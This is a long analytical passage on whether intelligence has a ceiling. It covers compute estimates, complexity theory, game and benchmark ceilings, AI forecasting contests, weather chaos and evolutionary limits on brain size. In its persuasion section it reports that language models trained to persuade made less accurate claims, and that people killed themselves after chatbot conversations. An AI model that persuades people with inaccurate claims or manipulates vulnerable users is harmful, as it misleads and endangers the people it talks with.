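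The software figure, the largest of the three for a computer on Earth, does not come from physics. Forethought starts from the 10^24 operations a brain performs in a human lifetime. It then projects that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 is as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which accounts for the first 5 orders of magnitude in the software figure.

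Another 4 to 10 come from a judgment that people are far from ideal learners. They spend little of their lives in focused study, the material could be better, and evolution had to build brains within biological constraints. Adding these gives a range of 9 to 15, and 12 is the midpoint.

All of these inputs are guesses to some degree, and the assumption about usefulness seems especially doubtful. A large language model learns far more facts, languages and technical subjects than any one person. If a model used 100,000 lifetimes' worth of computation but learned as much as 1,000 different people, it would be only 100 times less efficient than a person, and 3 of the first 5 orders of magnitude would disappear. The range is also very wide, from a billionfold improvement in software at the low end to a million times more than that at the high end.

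Even if the estimate is right, effective compute is an input, and a trillionfold increase in it need not make a system a trillion times more capable, even if we could say what that meant. With 32 more orders of magnitude, a machine would predict the flips of a biased coin no better than before, because the irreducible error would be the same. On other tasks, the same increase might make a very large difference. Forethought's numbers are a good reason to doubt that physics will stop AI progress near its present level, but we can't infer a level of capability from them.

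### The best program for a given computer

Intelligence has a maximum on any fixed piece of hardware. A computer with *N* bits of memory can hold at most 2^*N* different programs. Each program has some expected score on any chosen test, and a finite set of scores must contain a highest one. At least one program therefore achieves that score, and no other software can give the computer a higher expected score on that test.

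The argument is valid, but it doesn't show how good the best program is. It applies equally to a pocket calculator and the largest data center, and it would hold whether today's software were nearly perfect or far from it. Similarly, there are finitely many thousand-word poems in English, so one of them must be the best by any given standard, but we can't infer from this how much better it is than Keats's poems.

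Finding the best program by trying them all is infeasible. The number of possible programs that fit in one gigabyte of memory has about 2.4 billion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The maximum also applies only while the hardware stays fixed, and a machine that can acquire more memory can exceed it.

### Problems that grow exponentially

The difficulty of a problem can set a tighter limit than physics does. Suppose a lock has *n* switches, opens for only one combination, and gives no hint when some of the switches are right. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. Forty extra switches multiply the work by about a trillion, so a computer that could open a 60-switch lock in a day would have to be about a trillion times as powerful to open a 100-switch lock in the same time.

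Some of Forethought's totals show how much the benefit of extra computing power depends on the type of problem. Multiplying computing power multiplies the size of the problem one can handle if the task takes *n*² steps, but adds only a little to it if the task takes 2^*n* steps.

| Increase in computing power | Task that takes *n*² steps | Task that takes 2^*n* steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | *n* can be a million times larger | *n* can be 40 larger |
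| 10^23 | *n* can be about 300 billion times larger | *n* can be 76 larger |
| 10^32 | *n* can be 10^16 times larger | *n* can be 106 larger |

But the number of steps depends on the method, and a better method can help more than better hardware. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* switches can be set to satisfy a long list of conditions, each of the form "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". Trying every setting takes 2^*n* steps. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), an entry in an online list of open problems, the best method known in August 2026 took about 1.307^*n*. With 2^60 steps, trying every setting works for 60 switches, while the better method works for about 155. With a trillion times more computing power, trying every setting would still work for only about 100 switches.

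Most computer scientists believed that every method for 3-SAT must take exponential time, meaning some number greater than 1 raised to the power *n*. Hundreds of results rested on this belief, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it by finding a faster method. Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that the method's running time grows roughly as exp(*n*/√log *n*).

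The refutation has no immediate practical use. Taken literally, that rough formula implies that the new method overtakes the old one only beyond about a million switches, where both would need a number of steps with more than 100,000 digits. But the refutation does undermine one argument for a ceiling. Raye is right that better heuristics cannot change the complexity of a problem, but people can be wrong about what that complexity is, so a supposed limit on all possible minds may turn out to be a limit on the methods people have thought of.

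### NP-hard problems and approximate answers

Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method. NP contains those for which an efficient method can check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes". An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so an efficient method for any NP-hard problem would provide one for every problem in NP. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is NP-hard, and so are many problems in scheduling and planning.

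Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack efficient methods, and the question of whether P equals NP is still open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it because AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

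That proof concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers by adding and multiplying them. It shows that the number of operations needed must eventually exceed every fixed power of the table's size *n*. The stronger of the two results, Anthropic's, gives a minimum that grows as exp(log^(4/3) *n*), up to an unknown constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1, a table with a thousand rows needs at least about 500,000 operations, which is fewer than the number of entries in the table. The best known method needs about 2^1000. Mathematicians therefore know that a limit exists for this problem, but almost nothing about where it lies.

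The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns when even a nearly best answer is too hard to find. It can be stated in terms of a large set of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknown whole numbers, with the numbers wrapping around like the hours on a clock. If all the equations are consistent, the problem is easy, because once one guesses a value for one unknown, the equations determine the others in turn.

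A few bad equations make this method fail, because errors spread along the chain. Khot conjectured that they make every efficient method fail. According to his conjecture, if the "clock" has enough hours, finding an assignment that satisfies just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies 99% of them.

An OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture in a release of October 6, 2026. The main consequence, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*, is that for a range of optimization problems it is NP-hard to get an approximation even slightly better than semidefinite programming provides. This standard technique replaces yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities, solves the easier problem that results, and rounds the answer. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) had explained that a proof would identify the best algorithm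 for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, such as the seating preferences of wedding guests.

One hard problem is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson used semidefinite programming to design an efficient method that guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the unique games conjecture is true, no efficient method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. In that case people reached the ceiling on this one measure three decades ago, and no superintelligence could efficiently guarantee a better result.

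People were also fairly close to the limit in multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI has now proved the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, the difference between 2.37 and 2.25 is a factor of about three, ignoring constant factors, which made the record-setting human methods too cumbersome to use. Researchers had been looking for the exact exponent since 1969, so the ability to reach a limit can differ greatly even when little improvement remains possible.

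### Whether hard problems imply a low ceiling

One could argue from these results that intelligence has a low ceiling. Many important tasks, from logistics to engineering design, contain NP-hard problems. If P and NP differ, no mind can solve such problems efficiently, so extra intelligence would help little with them.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because NP-hardness describes the worst cases. If P and NP differ, every efficient method for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but those may be rare or contrived. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, note that programs often solve SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, very efficiently in practice, although some practical instances still defeat them. Ryan Williams, in an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, says that SAT solvers are now widely used for verification,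 which means checking designs and programs for errors.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a traveling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible tours has almost 99,000 digits. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour 855,597 units long, and by June researchers had shown that any better tour could be at most 69 units shorter, less than a hundredth of a percent. In May 2004, after computations equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine, they proved that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest.

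From then on it was certain that no superintelligence could improve the route. But this ceiling was low enough that the researchers' programs had already reached it. Despite NP-hardness, they had found the best route and far outdone anyone who tried to plan it by hand.

A more general weakness in the argument is that computational difficulty applies to people too, so it can't by itself limit how far machines surpass them. If neither can solve the worst cases, the comparison depends on factors such as which cases each can solve, how good their approximations are and how long they take. An argument for a low ceiling would have to show that people already get close to the best achievable answers on the cases that arise in practice. That may be true of planning some delivery routes, but each task needs its own evidence.

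Raye's wider list of limits has the same gap. It includes Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given interesting behavior. Raye infers that a superintelligence would have to simulate other superintelligences to know what they will do. But the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program, and engineers regularly prove that a particular program will never make a particular error. Raye does not argue for a ceiling near human level, and he expects that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce "absurd amounts of knowledge".

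Difficult problems protect people best in cryptography, because cipher designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. Under Landauer's limit, trying every key of a cipher with 256-bit keys, at one bit erasure per key, would use the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years. No amount of intelligence would make that search feasible, so a more intelligent attacker would look for a flaw in the cipher that makes the search unnecessary. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no such flaw. Even an answer to the P versus NP question would not show whether a given cipher is secure in practice. Basu and Sabin (2026) point out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that a given cipher could still be weak if P and NP differ, and that if they are equal, the resulting method could still be too slow to use.

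## Tasks on which nobody could do much better

The task ceiling is the best possible performance on a single task. Researchers know it exactly for a few games and can estimate it for some other tasks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think trained people are already close to this ceiling in many fields, and forecasting tournaments and persuasion experiments now allow a partial test of that view.

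### Games and exams with a ceiling

In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that a game of checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Their program, Chinook, can always avoid losing, so even a superintelligence could never beat it. The best human players had already come close to this ceiling. Marion Tinsley, the dominant champion of the twentieth century, lost only a handful of games in about four decades.

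Nobody has solved chess, but there are signs that chess programs are close to perfect play. Chess ratings predict what share of the points a player will take from an opponent, with a draw counting as half a point. For a player whose rating is *D* points higher, the expected share is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

The highest chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey observes that the best programs improved more slowly as they neared a level somewhere above 3,500. People and programs mostly play in separate pools, so the comparison is rough, but a lead of 618 rating points would mean scoring about 97%, with a draw counted as half a win.

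Ratings have to flatten near perfect play if, as most experts believe, perfect chess is also a draw. Suppose a program draws 19 of every 20 games against a perfect opponent and loses the other. The perfect opponent takes 52.5% of the points, which by the rating formula is a lead of only 17 points. No successor, however intelligent, could get further ahead by playing this program. Flattening doesn't prove that play is nearly perfect, though, because two programs with the same blind spots would also draw most of their games. Howey guesses that computers in general will hit a limit at "some multiple beyond us", which is high enough that worries about superintelligence would still apply.

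Errors in a test can limit scores even when models could still improve at the subject. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of language models on subjects from astronomy to international law. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Scores rose more slowly after GPT-4 because there were almost no marks left to gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test released in early 2025, the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in little more than a year.

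When models become too capable for a test, their scores don't always level off. The research group METR measures the length of programming tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR had too few difficult ones left to estimate its ability precisely, and the estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about irreducible error

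Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) treat chess as an exception in *AI as Normal Technology*. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they argue that human limitations rarely matter enough in real tasks for AI to do much better than people, because much of the remaining error is irreducible.

They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes the second prediction more broadly, as a claim about mass persuasion.

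A high irreducible error does not by itself put people near the limit. Their own mistakes must also be small. One common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, separates the two. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the best possible forecast is *p* and someone forecasts *q*, their expected score is

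*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's own error. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of 0.21, while someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Almost all of the second forecaster's score is irreducible error, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

But even when a score is near the limit, gaining that last hundredth can bring a lot of money or advantage. If a betting market also puts the chance at 60%, a contract that pays $1 when the event happens costs 60 cents and is worth 70 cents on average. The perfect forecaster makes an expected profit of 17% on every such bet.

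An early study also gave reason to doubt that ordinary trained judgment was at the limit. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes the 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. At 300 days ahead, superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. Anyone who had studied only the regular forecasters might have attributed their extra errors at 300 days to chance.

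### AI against expert forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of professional forecasters and a team of AI programs, or bots, which makes it a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

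| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer team consisted of the ten best bots, and it faced ten professionals. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. The choice of bots made a much larger difference, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

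Other results from 2026 are similar. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. This was sooner than the institute itself had expected. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay published earlier that year in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, had cited its projection of parity by mid-2027. In September AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of human and machine entrants. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) also changed his mind. A year before, he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the matter.

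However, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly outperform human forecasters, and on these question sets it has mostly just matched them. De Neufville explains that "parity" means the statistics cannot distinguish the two. Four of the ten Metaculus professionals still beat every individual bot. AI may also be weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year before November 2026, when experts still thought top superforecasters were better.

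If people are close to the irreducible error, AI scores should climb quickly and then stop at about the human level. The record so far fits that, but it fits equally well with steady improvement that happens to be crossing the human level now. Two close seasons can't distinguish these possibilities, though another few years of tournaments probably could.

Profits on betting markets hint that forecasts can still improve. Hindustan Times reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 between June and September by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history, so luck and selection must explain some of it, and beating a market is not the same as beating a team of superforecasters. Still, profits like these would be hard to make if market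 prices already reflected everything one could know.

### Experiments on persuasion

*ai is not normal technology* also disputes the prediction about persuasion, citing a 2025 trial in which Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate an assigned topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive in 64% of the cases where humans and AI were not equally persuasive. Its odds of moving a participant toward its view were 81% higher than those of a person without such facts. Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

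This is decent evidence against a ceiling at the level of ordinary people in short debates, especially since GPT-4 was already an old model. But the prediction was about trained persuaders and decisions that harm the person who makes them. The human opponents here were not trained persuaders, and people lose nothing by changing their minds about a debate topic.

In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran larger experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalization and larger models made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The gains from training and instructions imply that the ordinary models were well below the ceiling, though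 the experiments did not compare the best versions with the best human persuaders.

*ai is not normal technology* also points to people who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. These cases are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but nobody knows how many of the deaths would have happened without the chatbot, or what a skilled human manipulator would have achieved. The prediction about persuasion is therefore still largely untested, and no ethics board would approve the most direct experiment.

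### Chaos and the weather

Chaos is one reason some errors may be impossible to reduce in practice, even for a mind that knows all the relevant laws. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two states that look identical soon become very different.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half, and new instruments make the starting measurements a thousand times more precise. The smaller error must double about ten times, which takes 15 days, before it is as large as the old error was at the start, since 2^10 is 1,024. The thousandfold gain in precision therefore extends useful forecasts by about 15 days. Extending them by 90 days instead would require measurements about 10^18 times more precise.

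This calculation has steeply diminishing returns but no ceiling. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that forecasts of the real atmosphere do have a ceiling. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems. Once measurements are good enough to capture the large features, extra precision mainly removes errors in the small ones, which grow back within hours. If, for example, one halving of the error extended the forecast by a week, the next by half a week, the next by a quarter, and so on, the total gain could never exceed two weeks. Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks.

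AI models have improved forecasts within this limit. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on decades of weather records, and on forecasts up to ten days ahead it beat the leading conventional system on 90% of the measures its developers compared. Whether such models can forecast more than two weeks ahead is less clear. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts fitted the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

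No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the later weather. The experiment was meant to show what near-perfect measurements would allow, but some of the adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the errors fell by 21% at most, and the benefit peaked after four days. Tobias Selz and George Craig also found in 2023 that tiny errors grow far too slowly in Pangu-Weather, which wrongly implies that there is no limit to how far ahead one can forecast. If GraphCast has the same defect, the experiment can't settle where the limit is. Two weeks is still a reasonable estimate, but it is less certain than before.

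Daily forecasts are already useful for roughly ten days, so people with supercomputers are fairly near this ceiling. The same may be true of some political events, but nobody has measured how fast errors double in politics, and the figure for weather may not apply. Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits action. For example, an engineer who can't predict next March's weather can still design a roof to withstand it.

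### Proteins and mathematics

A long plateau in human performance shows only that the methods people were using had stopped improving. The ceiling has sometimes been much higher, as it was for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to *ai is not normal technology*, attempts had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. During the stall, someone could have argued that the remaining 60% was irreducible, much as in the argument about elections.

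Mathematics is an even clearer example. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers as resolved within six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. In November the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) quotes the organizations behind Lean and its main library as having "full confidence" in the proof.

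Open problems are an unfair sample in one respect, because they are by definition the ones that people have failed to solve, so the effort machines needed is more informative than the number of solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release of October 6 covered 372 problems, with full solutions to 63% and solutions in special cases for another 27%. On average, each result took a publicly available model about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) adds that OpenAI mostly used a single prompt. Specialists had failed for decades to solve some of these problems, so mathematicians cannot have been close to the best possible performance on them.

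Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, so most did not come from searching through huge numbers of cases for a counterexample, which would be a less general kind of success. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples were a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so its model failed on more than 90% of them. That failure rate doesn't show a ceiling either, because little effort went into each problem. The proofs are also little evidence of how useful such ability is. Aaronson knows of no direct practical application for any of the October results, though he expects some if people come to understand the ideas.

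### Tasks that are easy to check

Proofs are unusual in that a computer can check them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly. To judge whether there is a ceiling, we need to know whether machines lag on open-ended tasks because little improvement is possible there or because such tasks are harder to learn.

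Automatic checking helps in two ways. During training, a developer can give a model practice on a very large number of problems and reward correct answers automatically. After training, the model can try a problem repeatedly and keep an answer that passes the check. If each independent attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct proof, which the checker will find. Without a checker, someone has to choose among 300 attempts that may all look plausible, and a random choice has a 1% chance of being right.

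Neither advantage depends on where the ceiling is. A machine could be excellent at proofs and poor at business strategy even if both tasks left equal room to improve on human performance.

Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion that talking with the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking with a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith thinks AI may never do much better than thoughtful people at such decisions, because there may be no better answer to find. He is probably right about lunch, but the claim is less plausible for running a company or choosing a research program, where people with similar information get very different results, partly because of luck.

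The two explanations are difficult to separate because performance is hard to measure. Lee points out that even people's work is hard to judge in real workplaces, where goals change along the way and people may disagree about whether a job was done well. Suppose a machine's plans were always better than a person's, but judges picked the worse plan a quarter of the time. The machine would win 75% of comparisons, and so would any improved version of it. A researcher could mistake the effect of the judges' errors for a limit on the machine's ability, much as wrong answers in MMLU's answer key could be mistaken for a limit on knowledge.

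The same divide exists within mathematics. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, says that AI does in minutes some things that used to take hours, but estimates a personal productivity gain of only about 50%. The job includes coming up with ideas for theorems, proving them and reorganizing the results, and AI is still bad at some of this. In a letter reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 28 Fields Medal winners warn that using open problems as tests for AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, tells a story, explicitly not a prediction, in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and mathematical progress stalls anyway.

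Forecasting lies between the extremes, because the answer arrives eventually. Developers can get feedback sooner by giving a model only the information that was available before some past event, asking it for a forecast and comparing the forecast with what happened. They can then change the model's instructions and repeat the test, which is impossible with a person who remembers the outcome. AI went from well behind professional forecasters to level with them in about a year, so at least one task that seemed to depend on judgment could be learned with enough feedback. Tasks that never produce a clear result may be different. Defector's essay *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* predicts that deductive fields will fall to AI first, since physics still needs experiments to decide between theories that are equally good on paper.

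### Whether task ceilings add up to a general one

If every task on a fixed list has a ceiling, then general ability across that list has one too, because an average of scores capped at 100% can't exceed 100%.

But the list of tasks isn't fixed. A system that masters ten new tasks every year keeps becoming more capable even if its score on each one stops at 100%. Some tasks, unlike checkers, can also become larger. Someone who can manage a ten-person project perfectly could still learn to manage one with a thousand people. General ability would have a ceiling only if, after some point, no improvement to a system would let it do any new or larger task, and ceilings on individual tasks don't establish that.

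A task ceiling also limits only how good the result can be, not how quickly or cheaply it can be produced. Two forecasters may be equally accurate even though one takes weeks and the other minutes. Astral Codex Ten notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. An AI that was no more accurate but far cheaper could forecast the consequences of every option in a plan, including many that nobody would pay a team to examine.

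For Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, though, it would be enough if the tasks that bring power over other people, such as political forecasting and persuasion, had low ceilings, even if the ceiling in mathematics were high. Low ceilings there would remove some of the advantages that stories about superintelligence usually assume, such as foreseeing every countermove or talking anyone into anything. But a machine that forecast elections no better than a good team of people could still be far ahead of them in writing software, finding security flaws or designing proteins. The evidence of 2026 gives little reason to expect a ceiling near human level in those fields.

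## Why human brains are no more capable than they are

One argument for a nearby ceiling is based on evolution rather than on examining tasks one by one. Greater intelligence helped our ancestors find food, make tools and outwit rivals, so natural selection should have kept raising it until the drawbacks of further gains outweighed the benefits. Human brains stopped growing tens of thousands of years ago. According to this argument, if selection stopped at our level, there must be little to gain above it.

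*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turns this reasoning into a test for drugs and genetic changes meant to improve people. Anyone proposing such a change should be able to answer "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer. The body may have evolved for conditions that no longer hold, the new trait may be good for people without giving them more descendants, or evolution may have lacked the means to produce it. Someone who expects machines to surpass human brains can give all three answers.

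### What a larger brain costs

The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but accounts for about 20% of its energy use at rest. In newborns the share is 65%, according to Douglas Fox's 2011 Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence*. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues concluded that the brain uses only 5% more energy during demanding tasks than at rest, as Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports. A larger brain therefore increases the energy an animal needs even at rest.

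A larger brain also needs a larger skull, which has to fit through the birth canal, and walking upright keeps the birth canal narrow. Babies could do more of their growing after birth, but Bostrom and Sandberg point out that slower development was far riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is now.

Size also slows a brain down. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Wider axons, the fibers that carry signals between nerve cells, carry them faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes the signal only about 40% faster. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, its longest axons would have to carry signals twice as fast to keep the crossing time the same. At that rate, they would need to be four times as wide as well as twice as long, so they would take up 32 times the space in a brain with only eight times the volume.

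In species with larger brains, signals take longer to cross the brain, wiring fills more of its volume, and it is more divided into specialized regions with few long connections between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks this division is mostly a way of coping with the wiring problem rather than a sign of greater intelligence.

Nerve cells also cannot shrink much. They produce signals with ion channels, tiny valves that heat can open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one stray opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that an axon about 150 to 200 nanometers wide has so few that one stray opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

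Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies how neurons encode information, thinks it very likely that adding brain cells brings diminishing returns, which are not the same as a ceiling. Laughlin also expects diminishing returns, and doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light.

### Where selection stops

Natural selection stops enlarging a brain when the drawbacks of a slight increase in size equal the benefits, with both measured in surviving descendants. We can infer very little from that stopping point about how the benefits would continue if brains grew larger.

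Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra unit of brain requires 5 units of an animal's resources, and that the 20th unit brings in exactly 5. Growth stops at 20. For a machine, the requirement might fall to 0.005. If the benefit of the next unit is inversely proportional to the size already reached, so that it is 2.5 at 40 units and 0.5 at 200, growth continues to 20,000 units. If the benefit halves with every unit, growth stops at about 30. The animal's brain stops at 20 units in both cases, so its size can't be used to tell which case applies.

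Machines face much looser limits than brains do. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 400 calories a day, which a hunter-gatherer had to find in the wild. The same energy costs about five cents as electricity. A data center that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, and its size isn't limited by childbirth, as the size of a human head is.

Natural selection also favored intelligence only to the extent that it led to more offspring, whether or not it led to proofs or inventions. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann, by reputation perhaps the smartest person who ever lived, had only one child. Human intelligence could have stopped rising because more of it didn't lead to more children, even if it would have led to much more science.

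The evolutionary argument is stronger where a trade-off applies to computation in general. Noise, for example, limits how far transistors can shrink too, and signal delay affects machines as well as brains. But machines can go much further before these trade-offs limit them. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 meters a second, while signals in a wire travel at roughly half the speed of light. A machine 100 kilometers across could therefore pass a signal from end to end about as quickly as a brain passes one across 10 centimeters.

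### Whether selection had finished

The argument so far assumes that selection had reached its stopping point, which is doubtful. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage takes about 230,000 years to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, which is most of the time our species has existed. Even a mutation with a 10% advantage takes 2,300 years. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so selection has hardly begun to adapt brains to reading, mathematics or science.

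Culture also changes much faster than genes do. The first species intelligent enough to develop technology would therefore do so long before evolution could make it much more intelligent. We should expect such a species to be near the minimum intelligence required, and we can't infer the maximum from that.

People also vary widely in intelligence. Brain size correlates with measured intelligence at only about 0.3, and von Neumann was many times as productive as an average person with a brain less than twice the average size. The ordinary human level is clearly not the limit for a brain of roughly ordinary size and energy use. We can't tell from the variation among living people how far beyond von Neumann biology could go.

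Evolution also has no foresight, so it can get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse. Losing the appendix would probably have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection can't gradually eliminate it.

Rodent brains may be stuck in a similar way. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so doubling brain mass adds only about 60% more of them. In 2007 Jon Kaas and his colleagues found that most primate neurons stay small as the brain grows, so doubling the mass roughly doubles the number. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. The obstacle is one feature of how rodent brains are built, but a biologist who knew only rodents might have concluded that no brain could be much better.

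Yudkowsky also cites the growth of human brains as evidence. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have been well worth the energy it required during that growth.

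This inference isn't conclusive, because tougher competition between people could have raised the value of intelligence without any improvement in the brain's design. It also concerns the past, and Yudkowsky concedes that returns may have leveled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours and some people with large heads are born without killing their mothers. If returns did level off, he can't tell whether larger brains stopped improving thinking or whether people who thought better no longer had more children.

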